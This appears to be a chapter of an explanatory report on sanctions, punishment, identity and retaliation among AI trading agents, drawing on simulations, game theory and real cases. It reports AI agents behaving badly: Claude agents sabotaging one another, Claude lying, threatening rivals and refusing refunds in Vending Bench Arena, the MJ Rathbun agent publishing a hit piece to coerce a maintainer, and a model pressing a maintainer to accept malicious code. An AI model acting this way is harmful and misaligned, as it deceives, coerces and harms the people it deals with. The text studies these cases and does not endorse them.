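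The option to punish increased people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. It lowered the contributions of all six models by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In three of the middle-sized models, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but its contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5.

Teo then checked for revenge by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it dealt out in the next. The six correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, which means the two had little or no linear relationship. Two of the models that punished high contributors also did so in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Teo concludes that this punishment was a reflex rather than retaliation.

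That conclusion may be too strong. None of the prompts that Teo prints tells an agent about punishment from earlier rounds. When deciding whom to punish, an agent saw only what each member had just contributed. If agents never learned that others had punished them, they could not take revenge or improve their behavior in response, so the weak correlations and the lack of any increase in contributions would be unsurprising. In a marketplace, a sanction therefore has to come with a notice of what it was for. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' study likewise became more honest only after they received a note about their falling reputation.

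The correlations also measure only whether agents strike back at others after being punished themselves. A low figure would be good, because punishing the punishers starts feuds, but an agent with a low figure might still punish cheats. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models that Pal and colleagues tested retaliated every time they were told that a partner had cheated them.

Teo calls the choice of targets a secondary finding that needs replication, because it changed with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt. The program that parsed the agents' answers also counted any it couldn't parse as no punishment. Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, and its smaller models may not have understood the game. An owner could guard against such mistakes in any model by having ordinary code check for evidence of cheating, such as a missing delivery, before the agent can spend anything on punishment.

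### Is punishment rare because it works?

Vallinder and Hughes tested costly punishment in a market-like setting where agents never met the same partner twice. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each. In every round, half were donors and could give some units to a partner, who received double the amount. Donors saw what their partner had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

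After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs. In a second version, a donor could also spend some of its units to take twice as many from its partner.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increase |
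| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

Claude's agents did best with the option to punish, but they used it in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in roughly 7,200 encounters across the five runs. If punishment helped, it must have done so mainly as a threat. The prompt did warn every agent that others might punish it.

Chance could also explain much of the increase. Even without punishment, three of Claude's five runs developed high cooperation and two did not. First-generation donations averaged 50% or more in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. When such small initial differences can decide the outcome, five runs with punishment are weak evidence of its effect.

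GPT-4o's agents also punished rarely, but deterrence cannot be the reason, because they donated little and their donations declined over the generations, leaving plenty of free riders to punish. Their behavior is consistent with second-order free riding, since a donor that punished a mean partner would never meet it again, and any improvement in the partner's behavior would benefit only other agents. Another possible explanation is that the donor could penalize the partner by giving nothing, without spending any of its own resources. Vallinder and Hughes did not test which explanation was right.

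Gemini's agents had the opposite problem and punished so much that they made themselves poorer. The rules may have encouraged this. Only the richer half survived, so an agent could improve its chances by spending 1 unit to take away 2 from a rival, whatever the rival had done. Owners who replace agents that earn less than their competitors would create a similar incentive.

Most owners are more immediately tempted to save the money, because an owner pays the whole cost of any punishment its agent carries out but shares the benefit with every other trader in the market. An owner may therefore prefer to switch off punishment even in an agent that punishes the right targets at a sensible price.

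## What a sanction can take from a software agent

A buyer that pays $1 to cost a dishonest seller $3 in sales wastes the dollar if the seller has already reopened under another name, if the seller's software doesn't register the lost sales, or if the software has instructions to keep cheating regardless.

A sanction can deter a software agent only if other traders can recognise the agent afterwards and it has something to lose, such as money, customers or access to a marketplace. The agent or its owner must also know about the loss, or expect it, and have a goal that the loss interferes with. Software can fail to meet any of these conditions, whereas most people meet them automatically, since a person has one body, remembers a fine and would rather have kept the money.

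### Copies, resets and fixed instructions

An owner can run a hundred copies of one program, so a boycott of one copy leaves ninety-nine in business. Copies can also be short-lived, and an agent that shuts down after twenty minutes has no future trade to lose, although the owner who launched it does. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary household in 2030 whose agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection and brings in other companies' agents to help. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell who the agent that approved the connection was working for.

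Owners can also alter an agent slightly and present it as a different one. Idowu and colleagues point out that if a platform sanctions "Model A," its developer might change 1% of the model's parameters and return with "Model A.1." There is no accepted standard for how much a model must change before it counts as a new agent.

Punishment may have no lasting effect on the agent itself. A language model's parameters normally stay the same while it trades, and its memory of earlier deals is text that its software saves and includes in later prompts. If the owner deletes that text, the agent treats its next customer as if nothing had happened. The threat of punishment can still influence the agent, but only if its instructions or the marketplace's rules mention the threat.

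An agent with fixed instructions may have information about a penalty and still not respond to it. A program whose only rule is to send every customer the cheapest file will do so whatever it loses. Programs that learn from rewards can be highly responsive to penalties. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. When the researchers added a penalty for pricing above the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it almost disappeared at the largest penalties. A cheated customer, unlike the researchers, does not control what a program learns from.

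Agents built on language models probably fall in between, because their response to a loss depends on their training and on the goals their owners have given them. If an agent doesn't respond, its owner can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. However, an owner with a thousand agents may not notice that one of them lost $3, and an owner who does notice may treat the loss as a cost of doing business.

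### What free names cost honest newcomers

Opening a fresh account is probably the easiest of these escapes, and the option makes trade worse even for agents that never use it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a large market in which traders meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are those of the book swap with 1 subtracted from each, which leaves the incentives unchanged. After every round, some traders leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a trader can freely drop its name and come back looking like a newcomer.

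If names were permanent, traders could sustain almost complete cooperation by being honest with everyone except those that had broken the rules in the previous round. Newcomers would get the same treatment as everyone else. This strategy fails when new names are free, because a trader can cheat, change its name and be treated as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay their dues. A newcomer performs its side of the deal, but an established trader sometimes takes the newcomer's book and gives nothing back. The newcomer accepts this because it will be an established trader in the next round if it is still in the market.

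If each trader has an 80% chance of staying for another round, established traders must cheat newcomers about 69% of the time to deter cheating among themselves. A newcomer's first round is then worth 0.89 on average, compared with 2.14 for an established trader. An established trader that cheats a partner and changes its name gains 1 now but has an 80% chance of losing the difference of 1.25 in the next round. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which cancels the gain.

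An honest newcomer gets 1.11 less in its first round than it would from a fair swap. It later recovers about half of this by cheating other newcomers. Over its whole time in the market, it can expect about 9.4, compared with 10 if names were permanent. Nobody receives the missing 0.6, because one-sided swaps create less value than honest ones.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which traders mistreat newcomers who have done nothing wrong. If traders distrusted newcomers only after a round in which somebody had cheated, they would still distrust them most of the time, because somebody in a large market makes a mistake in nearly every round. Limiting newcomers to small deals, as Idowu and colleagues' mildest form of exclusion might do, is less efficient than dues because the newcomer misses out on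 larger deals and no other trader collects what it loses.

A new seller's dues might be charging less than its rivals or delivering before the buyer pays, rather than being cheated. In the book swap, however, dues cannot keep a trader honest if it expects fewer than about 2.6 rounds. An established name is then not worth protecting, even when established traders cheat every newcomer. An agent launched for a single purchase is in this position unless it trades under its owner's name.

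A market could instead charge for each new name. If the fees went back to the traders, they would waste nothing in principle, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may also keep out honest traders who are poor. Names are easy to produce in bulk on ERC-8004, the blockchain registry for agents. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 transactions created almost half of the agents registered on Ethereum, with up to 182 agents in a single transaction. The 1% of wallets with the most agents owned 58.5% of the Ethereum agents. This doesn't prove that a few owners were hiding behind many names, because some platforms register agents for their users. On the Base blockchain, for example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

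Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to let each person obtain only one name per market. An intermediary checks who is applying but never learns which name the applicant gets. They compare the cryptography to a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary signs the outside, the signature goes through to the letter, and the applicant later shows the letter to other traders. Anyone using another kind of name would then look suspicious, so honest traders would no longer have to pay dues. For software agents, the intermediary would have to issue names to owners rather than programs, because otherwise an owner could get a new name by copying the program.

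### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

Even if new names are free, a seller with a long, good record loses that record when it changes its name. But a good record also brings in more business, which gives the seller more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this trade-off in agent markets, with no data from real ones.

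In the paper's numerical examples, an agent can steal 70% of the value customers entrust to it or earn an honest fee of 6%. With $100 entrusted per round, it can take $70 once or earn $6 every round. If the agent values each round at 0.8 times the one before, the honest fees are worth 6/(1 − 0.8) = $30 in total, and stealing pays better. At 0.95, they are worth $120, and honesty pays better. The two options are worth the same at about 0.91. This comparison leaves out the cost of starting over and whatever the agent earns under its next name.

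A better reputation does not change this comparison. If it leads customers to entrust the agent with $10,000 instead of $100, the agent's future honest earnings and the amount it can steal both grow a hundredfold. An impatient agent therefore gains more by cheating as its reputation improves, which is the opposite of what buyers hope for when they choose the highest-rated seller.

Gatta and colleagues also found that cheating was generally less attractive when the agent had to start again under a new name than when it could keep its old name with a lower score. A long record still attracts some customers after a bad review. This suggests that losing a name can be a sanction, as long as buyers connect the offence to the name and the agent has built up a valuable record under it.

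### Punishment in CoordX World

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested sanctions on agents that kept the same name throughout. Its simulated town, CoordX World, re-creates Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a population of agents running on the Grok model collapsed into violence. CoordX World has 25 places and ten agents, each with its own written profile and all running on a newer Grok model. Once per simulated hour, every living agent takes a turn, in which it can talk, vote, work, buy energy or use one of four crime tools: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson.

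An agent that punched or intimidated someone gained 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay at work. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and an agent was sanctioned as soon as a report against it was proved. In one version, the chance of proving a report matched the rate at which police in New South Wales clear up that type of crime, which is 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, every action left a digitally signed record, so an accurate report was always proved.

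The researchers ran each version five times. Each run of Study 2 lasted three simulated days, and agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime. Runs of Study 3 lasted two days, and agents could report from anywhere. Anchor, one of the ten agents, is told in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict."

| | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports | Crimes against reporters |
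|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no sanctions | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 2, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Study 2, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Study 3, uncertain proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| Study 3, certain proof | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

The sanctions didn't stop Anchor. In Study 3 it committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Seven of the eight sanctions with no later crime came just before the end of a run, when little time remained for another crime. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile called for.

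Even an agent that cared only about Influence would have had reason to continue. In Study 3, victims or witnesses reported about a third of crimes, and an offender lost 210 Influence when a report of intimidation was proven. The expected loss per crime was 0.33 × 210, or about 69, with certain proof, and 0.33 × 0.486 × 210, or about 34, with uncertain proof. Both are below the gain of 80, so p × L > G did not hold. For the sanction to deter, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes with certain proof, or 78% with uncertain proof.

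A larger sanction might not have stopped Anchor either. Study 2 also included some towns in which Influence had no effect. Crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three, so the agents do not seem to have committed crimes mainly to gain Influence. If Anchor was indifferent to gaining Influence, it was probably also indifferent to losing it.

The other nine agents matter more for deterring ordinary traders. In Study 3, they committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. They received only three sanctions between them, so few can have learned from their own punishment. They may have responded to the threat instead, since in one version they read in the prompt that a reported crime "is always proven," and in the other only that it might be. Certain proof and its announcement always came together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.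 The difference could also be partly due to chance, as results varied a lot between runs.

Reporting a crime was risky. In Study 2, offenders whose crimes were reported and proven went on to commit 61 crimes against the agents that had reported them, although 25 of those came from a single run. Fear of reprisal may keep victims from reporting crimes, as with eBay's two-way ratings.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues used one model and a few short runs, and most of the crimes came from one agent prompted to seek conflict. Two of the three authors designed the protocol that supplies the signed records, and all three designed its rule system, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data. The results are good evidence that a sanction can fail completely when it doesn't interfere with what an agent is pursuing, but weak evidence about how an agent with a commercial goal would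 respond. The other two studies in the paper dealt mainly with blocking crimes in advance.

### Tracing agents to their owners

An agent's owner might respond to a loss even if the agent does not, but the victim first has to know who the owner is. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the link between an agent and a legally recognised person or company "identity binding." They compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. An intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it for a lawsuit, or confirm to the other party in a deal only that a real person is responsible.

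Chan and colleagues also propose IDs for individual running copies of an agent. These could show which agent created a short-lived helper, and would let a platform restrict the copy that caused harm without shutting out every other user of the same model. An ID could also carry certificates about the agent, such as which tools it can use, but a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than those without one.

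To deal with owners who use many names, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting other agents see when several agents belong to the same owner. Traders could then refuse all of a cheat's agents at once, even without a court. Websites try to stop people from opening several accounts with checks such as asking for a unique phone or credit card number, but these checks are hard to scale.

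Registration can also fail after the initial check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists cases in which an agent runs an altered model behind its registered identity, or an owner denies responsibility for what the agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that would make such denials harder by linking each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. Without this information, an identifier shows that an agent was involved but not who is responsible for it.

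Governments have started work on this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Singapore treats identity as a core safeguard in its framework for agents, and that the United States launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where anyone dealing with an agent could look up its developer and capabilities.

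Tracing has drawbacks for honest owners, who may have good reasons to hide their agents' purchases from competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked identity records could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that thieves could steal IDs. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China that withholds owners' identities from the businesses involved and reserves disclosure for a lawful authority. This protects owners from one another but not from the authority. Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope would keep the name secret even from the issuer, but a victim could then punish only the name and would have nobody to sue.

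### Punishing the agent or the owner

In most trade, a fine on an agent is a fine on its owner, because the money in the agent's wallet belongs to the owner. The distinction between agent and owner matters more for other sanctions. A marketplace can cut off an agent's access to tools or messages within seconds, without knowing who owns it. Idowu and colleagues suggest such restrictions for agents that collude. The restrictions limit what an agent can do even if it has no memory and no interest in money, but the owner can replace it with another copy.

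A sanction on an agent's owner applies to every copy of the agent, and the owner can change the agents' goals. Whoever wrote Anchor's profile could have prevented most of the crime in CoordX World by rewriting the profile. Nobody in the experiment acted as an owner, so it provides no evidence of how owners would react to sanctions.

Arbel and colleagues call the ability to trace an agent's actions to a person "thin" identity, and argue that it is necessary but not enough. An owner may be abroad, dead, impossible to find or too poor to pay. If an owner has only $100 to lose and victims collect half the time, cheating is still profitable whenever it gains more than $50. Even a solvent, well-meaning owner cannot check every decision without losing much of the benefit of having an agent. Arbel and colleagues compare punishing only the owner to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an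 employee's murders but not the employee.

They therefore want the law to sanction agents directly as well, which requires "thick" identity, meaning a stable unit with coherent goals that a penalty can affect. They propose the A-corp, a company with human owners but AI managers. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a digital certificate that identifies it. Its managers would need its money and computing power to achieve anything, so in theory they would avoid fines and share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that managed this badly would run out of resources and disappear.

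This argument is plausible for agents whose goals require resources over a long period. It is less convincing for an agent like Anchor, which could pursue conflict until the money ran out. An A-corp would also need substantial assets, since one with a few dollars would have no more to lose than an agent using an anonymous wallet.

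## Force, sabotage and extortion

Anchor, an agent in CoordX World, was instructed in its profile to create conflict. Fines did not stop it, but switching off its server would have. Force can work on software that ignores penalties because it removes the means to act without having to change the agent's decisions.

Between software agents, force means interfering with something that belongs to another party, such as its computers, data, money or reputation. Refusing to trade is not force, because the agent is only withholding something of its own. An agent could use force by blocking a rival's access to a service, exhausting its computing budget with useless requests, feeding it false data, seizing its assets or publishing attacks on its owner. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents with conflicting instructions have already sabotaged one another.

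### What a fight costs

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas studied fighting as a use of resources that could have gone into producing something. Suppose two agents both claim $100 in a shared wallet, and each spends money on trying to lock the other out. In the simplest model, an agent's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If A spends x and B spends y, A's expected profit is

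100 × x/(x + y) − x.

If B spends $25, A does best by also spending $25, which gives it an even chance of winning and an average profit of $25. Its average profit would be only $18.57 if it spent $10, and $21.54 if it spent $40. B faces the same choice, so each agent spends a quarter of the prize and the fight wastes half of it.

Agents A and B would both do better by splitting the $100 wallet and keeping $50 each. But if B spends nothing on the fight, A can take the whole $100 by spending a few cents, so the agents are in another prisoner's dilemma. The waste grows with the number of claimants. Ten agents would spend $9 each, or $90 in total.

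The waste also depends on how much a small advantage in spending improves the odds of winning. A common model raises each side's spending to a power m, so that if A spends x and its rival spends y, A wins with probability x^m/(x^m + y^m). For m up to 2, two equal rivals each spend m/4 of the prize's value.

| m | Chance of winning when spending twice as much as the rival | Each side's spending in equilibrium | Share of the prize wasted |
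|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | $12.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | $25.00 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 74% | $37.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | $50.00 | 100% |

Above 2, the rivals have to vary their spending unpredictably, and their combined spending still averages the full value of the prize. Some conflicts between programs are probably this decisive. For example, when two trading bots race for the same opportunity, the one that is a millisecond faster can get everything.

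Hirshleifer concluded in 1995 that rivals with no ruler over them can settle into a stable balance only if fighting is not too decisive and each side earns enough to survive. Skaperdas showed in 1992 that two sides can remain at peace even when they meet only once and nobody enforces property rights, if effort spent on fighting has little effect on who wins. In his model the less productive side tends to have more power because it gives up less by turning to conflict, so an agent that is bad at its business could be a dangerous opponent.

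### When the ability to fight prevents fighting

Suppose the $100 now belongs to A, which can pay for defences before B decides whether to attack. B spends x dollars on attack, A spends y dollars on defence, and each dollar of defence offsets d dollars of attack, so B's chance of success is x/(x + dy). Attacking stops being worthwhile for B once dy reaches 100. When d is 1, A would have to spend the entire $100 to prevent an attack, so it does better by spending $25 and accepting a fight. When d is 5, $20 of defence is enough to prevent an attack, and A keeps the other $80. Prevention is A's best option whenever d is at least 2.

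Encryption takes very little computation and is extremely hard to break, so d is high for a well-protected wallet. But d is much lower for an owner's reputation, because a language model can write an accusation for a few cents and the owner may need hours to answer it.

An agent without good defences might still deter an attack by threatening to strike back. The condition is again p × L > G, where p is the chance that it strikes back. This chance is small if the first attack would disable the agent. When both sides are vulnerable in this way, each has a reason to attack first. Threats between programs are also hard to prove, because an agent that demonstrates a way into a rival's server shows the rival what to repair.

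### Charging honest traders for safety

An agent that can punish a cheat can usually punish an honest trader too, and can demand payment not to. Suppose an extorter can destroy 3 of any trader's wealth at a cost of 1 to itself, and demands 0.9 for every book swap. An honest trader that pays keeps 1.1 of the 2 it gets from the swap, while one that refuses loses 3. If traders can escape the extorter by leaving the market, it can't charge more than 1, because a trader that leaves still has a book worth 1. If they can't escape, it can charge almost 3.

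Carrying out the threat gains the extorter nothing directly, just as punishing a cheat gains the victim nothing in a one-off deal. But an extorter with a hundred targets collects 90 per round for as long as they believe the threat, so spending 1 to make an example of one of them is well worth it. The extorter also keeps the whole benefit, unlike a trader that pays to punish cheats. If agents can harm one another cheaply, a market could end up with a lot of extortion and very little punishment of cheats.

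Extortion can also weaken whatever deterrence exists, because a trader's losses then depend on whether it pays the extorter rather than on whether it cheated.

Agents can use the threat of bad reviews for extortion. Hostile ratings on ERC-8004 cost so little to post that an agent could profit by charging even a small sum to withhold one. eBay has long had a rule against threatening bad feedback to get something the listing didn't promise.

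Paying may not end the demands, since the extorter can return under a new name. A policy of never paying makes an agent a less attractive target, but only if the extorter knows about the policy and responds to it. A program with fixed instructions to punish every refusal will do so regardless of the policy.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing simulated vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents and to other training specific to business. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Claude Opus 4.8. An owner may well want an agent that others cannot push around, but this episode suggests that training an agent to resist hostility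 can lead it to bully others.

### Extortion between repeat partners

An agent can also extort a partner without force or an explicit demand. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that guarantee one player a larger share of the gains. In the book swap, one such strategy is to cheat whenever the partner cheated in the previous round, and to perform with a probability of 80% whenever the partner performed.

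A partner that always performs then averages 1.6 per round, while the extorter averages 2.2. Both would get 1 if they always cheated each other, so the partner gains 0.6 from the relationship and the extorter gains 1.2. Press and Dyson proved that this two-to-one ratio of gains holds over a long game whatever the partner does, so the partner can raise its own average only by raising the extorter's by twice as much. If the partner performs at random half the time, for example, it averages 1.3 and the extorter averages 1.6.

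Tit-for-tat is the same rule with 100% in place of 80%, and it gives both sides 2. At the other extreme, an extorter that performs only 50% of the time gets 2.5 and leaves an honest partner with 1, which is no better than mutual cheating.

How often the extorter can cheat depends on the continuation probability, δ. Performing lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, if there is a next round. The partner therefore does better by performing when δ is above 0.625. At δ = 0.8, the extorter could reduce its own rate of performing from 80% to 62.5% before an otherwise compliant partner had reason to cheat.

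These strategies work best against a partner that adjusts its own behavior to earn more without considering the other side's strategy. A partner that recognises the pattern can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms. It loses 0.6 per round by holding out, while the extorter loses 1.2, so its bargaining position is fairly strong. In a 2014 experiment by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, people played against extortionate and generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but ended up earning less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with extorters.

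Extorters also do badly against each other. Each performs only after the other has performed, and then only 80% of the time, so two of them soon end up cheating each other permanently and getting 1 per round. In simulations published in 2013, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that this makes extortion unstable in an evolving population.

A partner with other options can leave, since an honest trader elsewhere offers 2 per round instead of 1.6. But the partner's owner might not see a reason to leave, because a steady 1.6 still looks like a profit. The participants in Project Deal did not notice when a weaker agent was getting them worse prices.

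### Traps for trading bots

Bots on public blockchains have been taking money from one another for years. Transactions on Ethereum are often visible before they become final, and some bots search them for ways to profit. In a "sandwich" trade, a bot sees a pending purchase of a token, buys the token first, and sells as soon as the victim's purchase has raised the price. The victim pays more than it would have without the bot's trade, and usually has nobody to complain to.

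In 2021 a programmer set a trap for sandwich-trading bots, using a token that looked like an easy profit but returned only a fraction of its value to any outsider that traded it. Within hours the trap had taken 68 ether, Ethereum's currency, from the operation then responsible for most sandwich trades, and it took another 35 soon afterwards. It also emptied about 17 other bots. After a few days the bots' owners had adjusted them to recognise such tokens, and the trap stopped making money.

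The trap punished bots that preyed on ordinary traders, and it paid for itself, so free riding was not a problem. But a punishment that makes money is hard to tell apart from theft, and the programmer kept the money instead of returning it to the bots' victims. A person also chose the targets and designed the bait, and the software carried out the plan, so this was not retaliation by an agent.

In a much larger case, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from the owners of trading bots in roughly 12 seconds in April 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, they spent months preparing, studied how their targets traded, and later rejected requests to return the money. Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, alleging that they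 had lured the bots into a trap by exploiting a flaw in software that most of Ethereum's transaction checkers use.

The brothers' lawyers argued that this was a legitimate trading strategy. The jury deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial (Insurance Journal, 2025). The defence then asked for an acquittal. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that James's lawyer compared him to Avraham Eisenberg, who had made millions from a design flaw in the crypto platform Mango Markets and won an acquittal.

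Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found no evidence of material misrepresentation and noted that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct."

Clarke's ruling is narrow. She said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. Her decision does not bind other judges, and US prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal of this kind, so a higher court is unlikely to review it. For now, the owner of a bot that falls into a trap may not be able to recover the money under fraud law, at least if nobody told the bot anything false.

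Smaller attacks on bots are fairly common. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, examined 6,554 trading bots with unpublished code and found weaknesses in 1,046 of them. They showed on a private copy of the blockchain that an attacker could have robbed 394 of these, with potential losses of $10.6 million. They also identified 104 real attacks that had cost bot owners an estimated $2.76 million. Some owners conceal their code to deter attackers, but this also hides mistakes from the tools that would have found them. The study doesn't establish the attackers' motives, and although some may have wanted revenge, the money is enough to explain the attacks.

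### Decoys for unwanted crawlers

Website owners have their own grievance against some crawlers, the software agents that copy pages for search engines and AI companies. Crawlers are supposed to obey a file in which a site lists the pages they should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary, and some ignore the file.

In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads crawlers that ignore instructions not to crawl a site into a maze of AI-generated pages. The crawler wastes time and computing power there, and Cloudflare can identify it because it follows links that human visitors cannot see. Cloudflare filled the maze with accurate but irrelevant scientific material to avoid spreading misinformation. Nepenthes, a free program released a few months earlier, can also trap a crawler in an endless series of pages, but it can fill them with nonsense intended to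 spoil the data of any AI company that trains on it.

Both systems count as sanctions because they penalize the crawler's owner for what the crawler did. They act automatically, but people built them and decided in advance what would trigger them. Serving decoy pages also uses the website's own computing power, and a detection error could catch a welcome visitor such as a search engine.

The decoys are almost purely defensive. They affect only crawlers that visit, and do nothing to those crawlers' computers except answer their requests. This makes the decoys hard to use for extortion, and puts their owners in a much safer legal position than attacking the crawler's servers would.

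### The MJ Rathbun case

In the clearest public example of what looks like retaliation by an agent, the target was a person who had not cheated anyone. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

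Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions, and that its maintainers had reserved this task for beginners to learn on. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making. The agent had lost nothing it was owed. Its post still counts as retaliation under the definition used here if the agent treated the rejection as an injury. The post also shows why a victim's own judgement is a poor basis for punishment.

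According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the post was also an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The agent tried to shame him but did not offer to take the post down in return for his approval, so it stopped short of extortion. Rathbun (2026) listed its next steps in a follow-up post, *Two Hours of War*. They included watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down," possibly appealing to the other maintainers, and documenting future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights."

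Shambaugh did not give in, but about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. He spent hours that day writing a response. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article that attributed quotations to him, and later admitted that AI had invented them. Shambaugh suspects that the AI could not read his blog, which blocks AI crawlers, and made up something plausible instead.

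The agent may not have acted on its own. Shambaugh found that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software did the work, but it doesn't rule out a short instruction from a person. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it before it was published. After the agent reported the negative reactions, the owner's only advice was "you should act more professional." Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without being told to, 20% that the owner directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent.

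The owner also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. Its main rule was not to be an asshole. The owner doesn't know when some of these lines appeared, because the agent could edit the file. If the file is genuine, fairly ordinary encouragement to be assertive was enough to prompt the attack.

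The agent was hard to punish in return because it had no reputation it needed to protect and its owner was anonymous. The owner could switch it off at any time, but left it running for six days after the attack. When people blamed the owner, the agent nonetheless argued that an owner could do little to correct it except add a note to its instructions. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its account then went quiet.

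Anderson reports that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pressed a real open-source maintainer to accept malicious code during the institute's cybersecurity testing. The model used pressure to complete its task. It was not retaliating, since the maintainer had done nothing to it.

### Why owners may not strike back

A cheated seller might want its agent to break into the buyer's server and delete the dataset the buyer never paid for. In most countries this would probably be a crime, even if the buyer owed the money. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and deliberately damaging one, and makes no exception for victims. It also prohibits threatening to damage a computer in order to extort money. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly prohibits unauthorised access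 and damage, and the Budapest Convention, an international cybercrime treaty, requires its members to do the same.

A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have let hacking victims enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes, such as identifying the attacker or deleting stolen files. It failed to pass both times. A common objection was that victims often identify the wrong attacker, because hackers tend to work through other people's computers that they have taken over. An agent that responded to a thousand attacks a day and identified the attacker correctly nine times out of ten would retaliate against a hundred innocent parties daily.

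An owner who instructs an agent to strike back is in much the same legal position as one who strikes back personally. The owner's position is less clear if the agent decides to retaliate by itself, because the American offences generally require intent. The injured party could still sue the owner for negligence, and an owner who knew what the agent was doing and left it running would have a weak defence. Attacks on someone's reputation fall under defamation law, where the same difficulty arises when the author is not a person.

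Owners have much more freedom on their own systems. They can usually block a cheat, stop serving it, record what it did and show it decoy pages. They can also get permission in advance for stronger measures. For example, a software seller can inflict a serious loss without breaking into anything if its contract allows it to suspend a customer's access when payments stop.

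## How retaliation escalates and how it stops

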